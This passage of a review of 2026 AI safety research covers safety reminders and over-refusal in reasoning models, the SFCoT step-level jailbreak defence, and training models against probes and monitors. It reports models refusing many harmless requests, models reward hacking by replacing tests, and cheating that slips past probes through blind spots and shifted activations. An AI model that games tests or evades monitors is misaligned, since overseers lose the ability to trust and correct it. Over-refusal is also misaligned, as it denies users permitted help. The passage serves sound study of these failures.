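They also tested six methods that retrain the model, four by fine-tuning on safety-related traces and two by preference training or reinforcement learning. With one of them, ThinkSafe, Qwen3-8B answered 30.9% of harmful requests instead of 86.9%, but refused 44.6% of harmless ones instead of 6.0%. Some methods had the opposite effect. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples of STAR-1, gpt-oss-20b answered 71.7% of harmful requests instead of 26.5%, but refused only 14.8% of harmless ones instead of 44.9%. None of the nine methods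 tested lowered both error rates on any of the four models.

If Qwen3-8B had refused enough extra requests at random to match ThinkSafe's 30.9% rate of harmful answers, it would have refused about 67% of harmless requests instead of 44.6%. ThinkSafe was therefore more selective than random refusal, although it may only have made the model readier to refuse, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath did worse than random refusal. It refused 71.9% of harmless requests, while random refusal would have reduced harmful answers by the same amount and refused only about 59% of harmless requests. The researchers chose difficult prompts, so models would answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones much less often in everyday use.

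The reminders mostly reduced reconsideration in the trace. Ri and colleagues counted all changes of stance and, separately, those that significantly changed the refusal rate. Across three methods and four models, 22 of the 24 averages fell. With SafePath, for example, changes with a significant effect fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace in Olmo-3-7B-Think and from 0.14 to 0.05 in Phi-4-Reasoning. They interpret this as a loss of deliberation, but a reminder at the start may also leave less to decide. If it raises q, the probability of refusal, from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected sum of squared changes in q falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so large changes later in the trace must become rarer.

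A detector could reduce the side effects of a reminder by limiting it to suspicious traces. Suppose the detector from the first example decided when to use SafePath's reminder on Qwen3-8B, and the reminder affected flagged requests the same way as any others. Refusals of harmless requests would rise by 0.4 percentage points instead of 7.5, but harmful answers would fall by 7.5 points instead of 18.7. The real rise in refusals would probably be larger than 0.4 points, because the harmless requests that a detector flags are likely to be the ones the model refuses after a reminder.

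### Scoring and rewriting each step

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, propose a system that checks every written step of a trace and changes those that look unsafe. Each step gets three safety scores between 0 and 1, one from a list of sensitive words, one from a small language model that interprets the meaning, and one that considers the step in the context of the whole trace. The combined score is

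S = 0.3 × word score + 0.5 × meaning score + 0.2 × context score

A step with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 gets a combined score of 0.57. The system lets the model continue after a clearly safe step and ends the reasoning after a clearly unsafe one. For a step in between, it writes several paraphrases and scores them too. If the scores vary widely, it treats the step as possibly deceptive and rewrites it.

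On Qwen3-8B, 58.97% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without protection, 45.13% with a filter on the final output, and 12.31% with SFCoT. These percentages correspond to 115, 88 and 24 successes out of 195, the size of a sample the researchers say they used for quick validation and debugging. SFCoT may therefore be partly tuned to the prompts it was tested on. The researchers also don't compare SFCoT and the output filter at the same false-positive rate, so a stricter filter might have closed some of the gap.

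Checking paraphrases seems to have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.46% to 12.31%. This is a relative decrease of 33%, not the 49.9% reported in the paper. Rewriting steps instead of cutting the trace short prevented only three more successful attacks. Its main benefit was the quality of the responses, which a language model rated at 4.6 out of 5 with rewriting and 2.1 when the trace was cut short.

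Pan and colleagues don't report a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the methods in the previous comparison did most of their damage. Their general benchmarks give some reason for concern. The model kept 91.2% of its average performance, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 89.84% to 82.67%. They suggest that performance fell because the system rewrote or filtered some benchmark prompts with potential safety risks. If so, many of those interventions were false alarms, since few school mathematics problems are dangerous.

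### Training a model against the detector

A developer might also use a detector during training, by penalising the model whenever the detector finds harmful behaviour. The behaviour may then become rarer, but the detector may also stop recognising it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish two ways in which training can lower a penalty c that depends on a probe's score. For a text t that the model writes in response to a prompt x,

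∇E[c] = E[c × ∇ ln P(t | x)] + E[∇c]

where ∇ shows how a small change to the model's weights affects the quantity after it. Training on the first term makes penalised texts less likely. The second term changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. If the probe's score serves only as a reward, training uses just the first term. If the training algorithm also calculates how changes in the activations would lower the score, it uses both.

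When Fel and colleagues used both terms to discourage language models from exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, the models did so less often, but the original probe became much less accurate. A new linear probe, trained on the finished model, could detect the behaviour again. When they used the score only as a reward, the original probe remained largely reliable.

They recommend checking a failed probe in stages, first with a new linear probe, then a nonlinear one, then at another layer, and finally with a separate model. The order matters because one kind of probe can stop detecting information that is still in the network. In an image model, they removed the linear signal for a picture's background at one layer. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again two layers later.

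In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a probe can also weaken when its penalty is applied only through the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a reasoning trace, on programming tasks where it could get full marks by replacing the tests. In most runs, the model learned to do this despite the penalty. It first produced cheating answers that the probe already failed to recognise, and later its activations also shifted. By the end, the probe's score for the same text was on average 0.24 lower than with the original model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different tasks, models and probes, so it is unclear when reward-only training weakens the probe.

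The rewards explain why a detector's pattern of errors can matter more than its accuracy. The model received 0.5 for code that ran and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged its answer. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors at random, the expected rewards are

- cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

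Honest work receives a higher reward, but if the monitor consistently misses one style of cheating, answers in that style receive the full reward of 3.5, and training will favour them however accurate the monitor is on everything else. Consistent with this, simulated monitors with random errors and only 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were more accurate before training.

Wong and colleagues also tried removing flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in activations, but in some runs the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Keeping a second monitor out of training offers only partial protection. After a model was trained against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.
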